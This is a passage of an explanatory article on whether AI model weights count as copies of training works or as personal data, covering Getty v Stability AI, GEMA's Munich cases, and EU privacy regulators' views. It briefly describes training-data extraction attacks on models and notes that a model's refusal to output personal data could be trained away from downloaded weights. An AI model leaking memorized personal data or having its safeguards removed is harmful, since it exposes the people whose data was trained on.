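That left a claim about importing and distributing the finished model. British law forbids dealing in an "article" that is an "infringing copy", and an article made abroad can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. The High Court reasoned as follows:

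1. An article can be intangible, so a file of weights may count as one.
2. An infringing copy still has to be a copy, meaning that it reproduces the work, for example by storing it in some medium.
3. Stable Diffusion's weights did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs, so the model was not an infringing copy.

Getty had not tried to prove that the weights contained any of its works. According to *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025), Getty argued that it only had to show that making the weights would have been an infringement if done in the UK, because training involved copying the photographs. The judge answered that copying during training doesn't turn the resulting model into a copy.

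In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Adde (2026) summarizes the factual finding that, on the evidence, the weights had never contained copies of Getty's works. That doesn't establish that image models never memorize. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred training images from an early version of Stable Diffusion. They targeted the most duplicated images, and the attack failed for nearly all of them.

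The two rulings therefore conflict less than they appear to, because the model in the Munich case recited the disputed works and nobody had shown that the model in the London case did. The English court's reasoning is even compatible with the German result, since it treats storage "in any medium" as reproduction. A British claimant who could show that a model had memorized a particular novel would have a much stronger case than Getty's.

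### Appeals and later cases

Both rulings are being appealed. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich. Getty got permission to appeal in December 2025, when the judge said the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and for software generally. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in 2026 that the case was about to go before the Court of Appeal.

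Getty's appeal concerns whether an "infringing copy" has to contain a copy. If Getty wins, a model could be unlawful to import even if it has memorized nothing, and the measurements of memorization would hardly matter. The practical effect might be limited, though, because Stability imports the weights only for the downloadable version of its model, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out. The web version runs on servers abroad and would presumably be unaffected.

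GEMA won again in Munich on 31 July 2026, this time against Suno, a company whose model generates music. This ruling isn't final either. The case involved six songs, among them "Daddy Cool", "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". Suno denied copying them directly, but admitted using "Forever Young", among others, during development. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report in the German music magazine laut.de, the main issue was whether a company needs a licence to train on protected songs.

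The first case on generative AI to reach the EU's Court of Justice may leave the status of the weights undecided. The Hungarian publisher Like Company sued Google over its Gemini chatbot's use of news articles. On 3 November 2026, the court's adviser in the case, Maciej Szpunar, recommended that the court not answer the two questions about training. Nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles, and the right the publisher relied on covers only online uses. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) discusses training anyway, but warns that some of these views are provisional.

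Those views favour developers more than the Munich ruling does. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Szpunar thinks the text-and-data-mining exception usually permits training on protected works if the developer has lawful access to them and doesn't take them from obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries. A court could accept this and still agree with the Munich ruling, by holding that the exception covers the copies needed for training but not a text that stays in the finished model.

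More than a hundred lawsuits over generative AI and copyright are pending in the United States. Some early claimants argued that a model is an unlawful adaptation of every work in its training data, but courts generally rejected this argument. Lemley and Cooper distinguish it from the narrower claim that a particular model has memorized a particular work. U.S. courts had not yet ruled on that claim, and the fair-use decisions don't settle it because they concern the copies developers admit to making for training.

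### Personal data in the weights

European data protection law raises a similar question, because people have rights over personal data that a company stores. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that language models don't store personal data. It reasoned that the weights hold only fragments of words and learned relations between them, which don't identify anyone. On this view, the law wouldn't cover storing a model, though it could still cover a chatbot's outputs. A person could ask a company to correct those outputs but would have no such right over the weights.

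The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, did not accept this as a general rule. Its Opinion 28/2024, from December 2024, calls for a case-by-case assessment. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. The assessment must consider all the means the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

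The Board's test resembles the one that Lemley and Cooper predict for copyright, since both depend on what people can get out of a model. But the Board sets a much lower threshold and counts deliberate attacks. The evidence fits the Board's approach better than Hamburg's. Zhang and Mireshghallah got DeepSeek-V3.1 to list real email addresses of Enron employees, so the fragments of those addresses had evidently kept their connection to real people. Refusing to list such addresses would not be enough for a model to pass the Board's test if someone could reasonably be expected to download its weights and train the refusal away.
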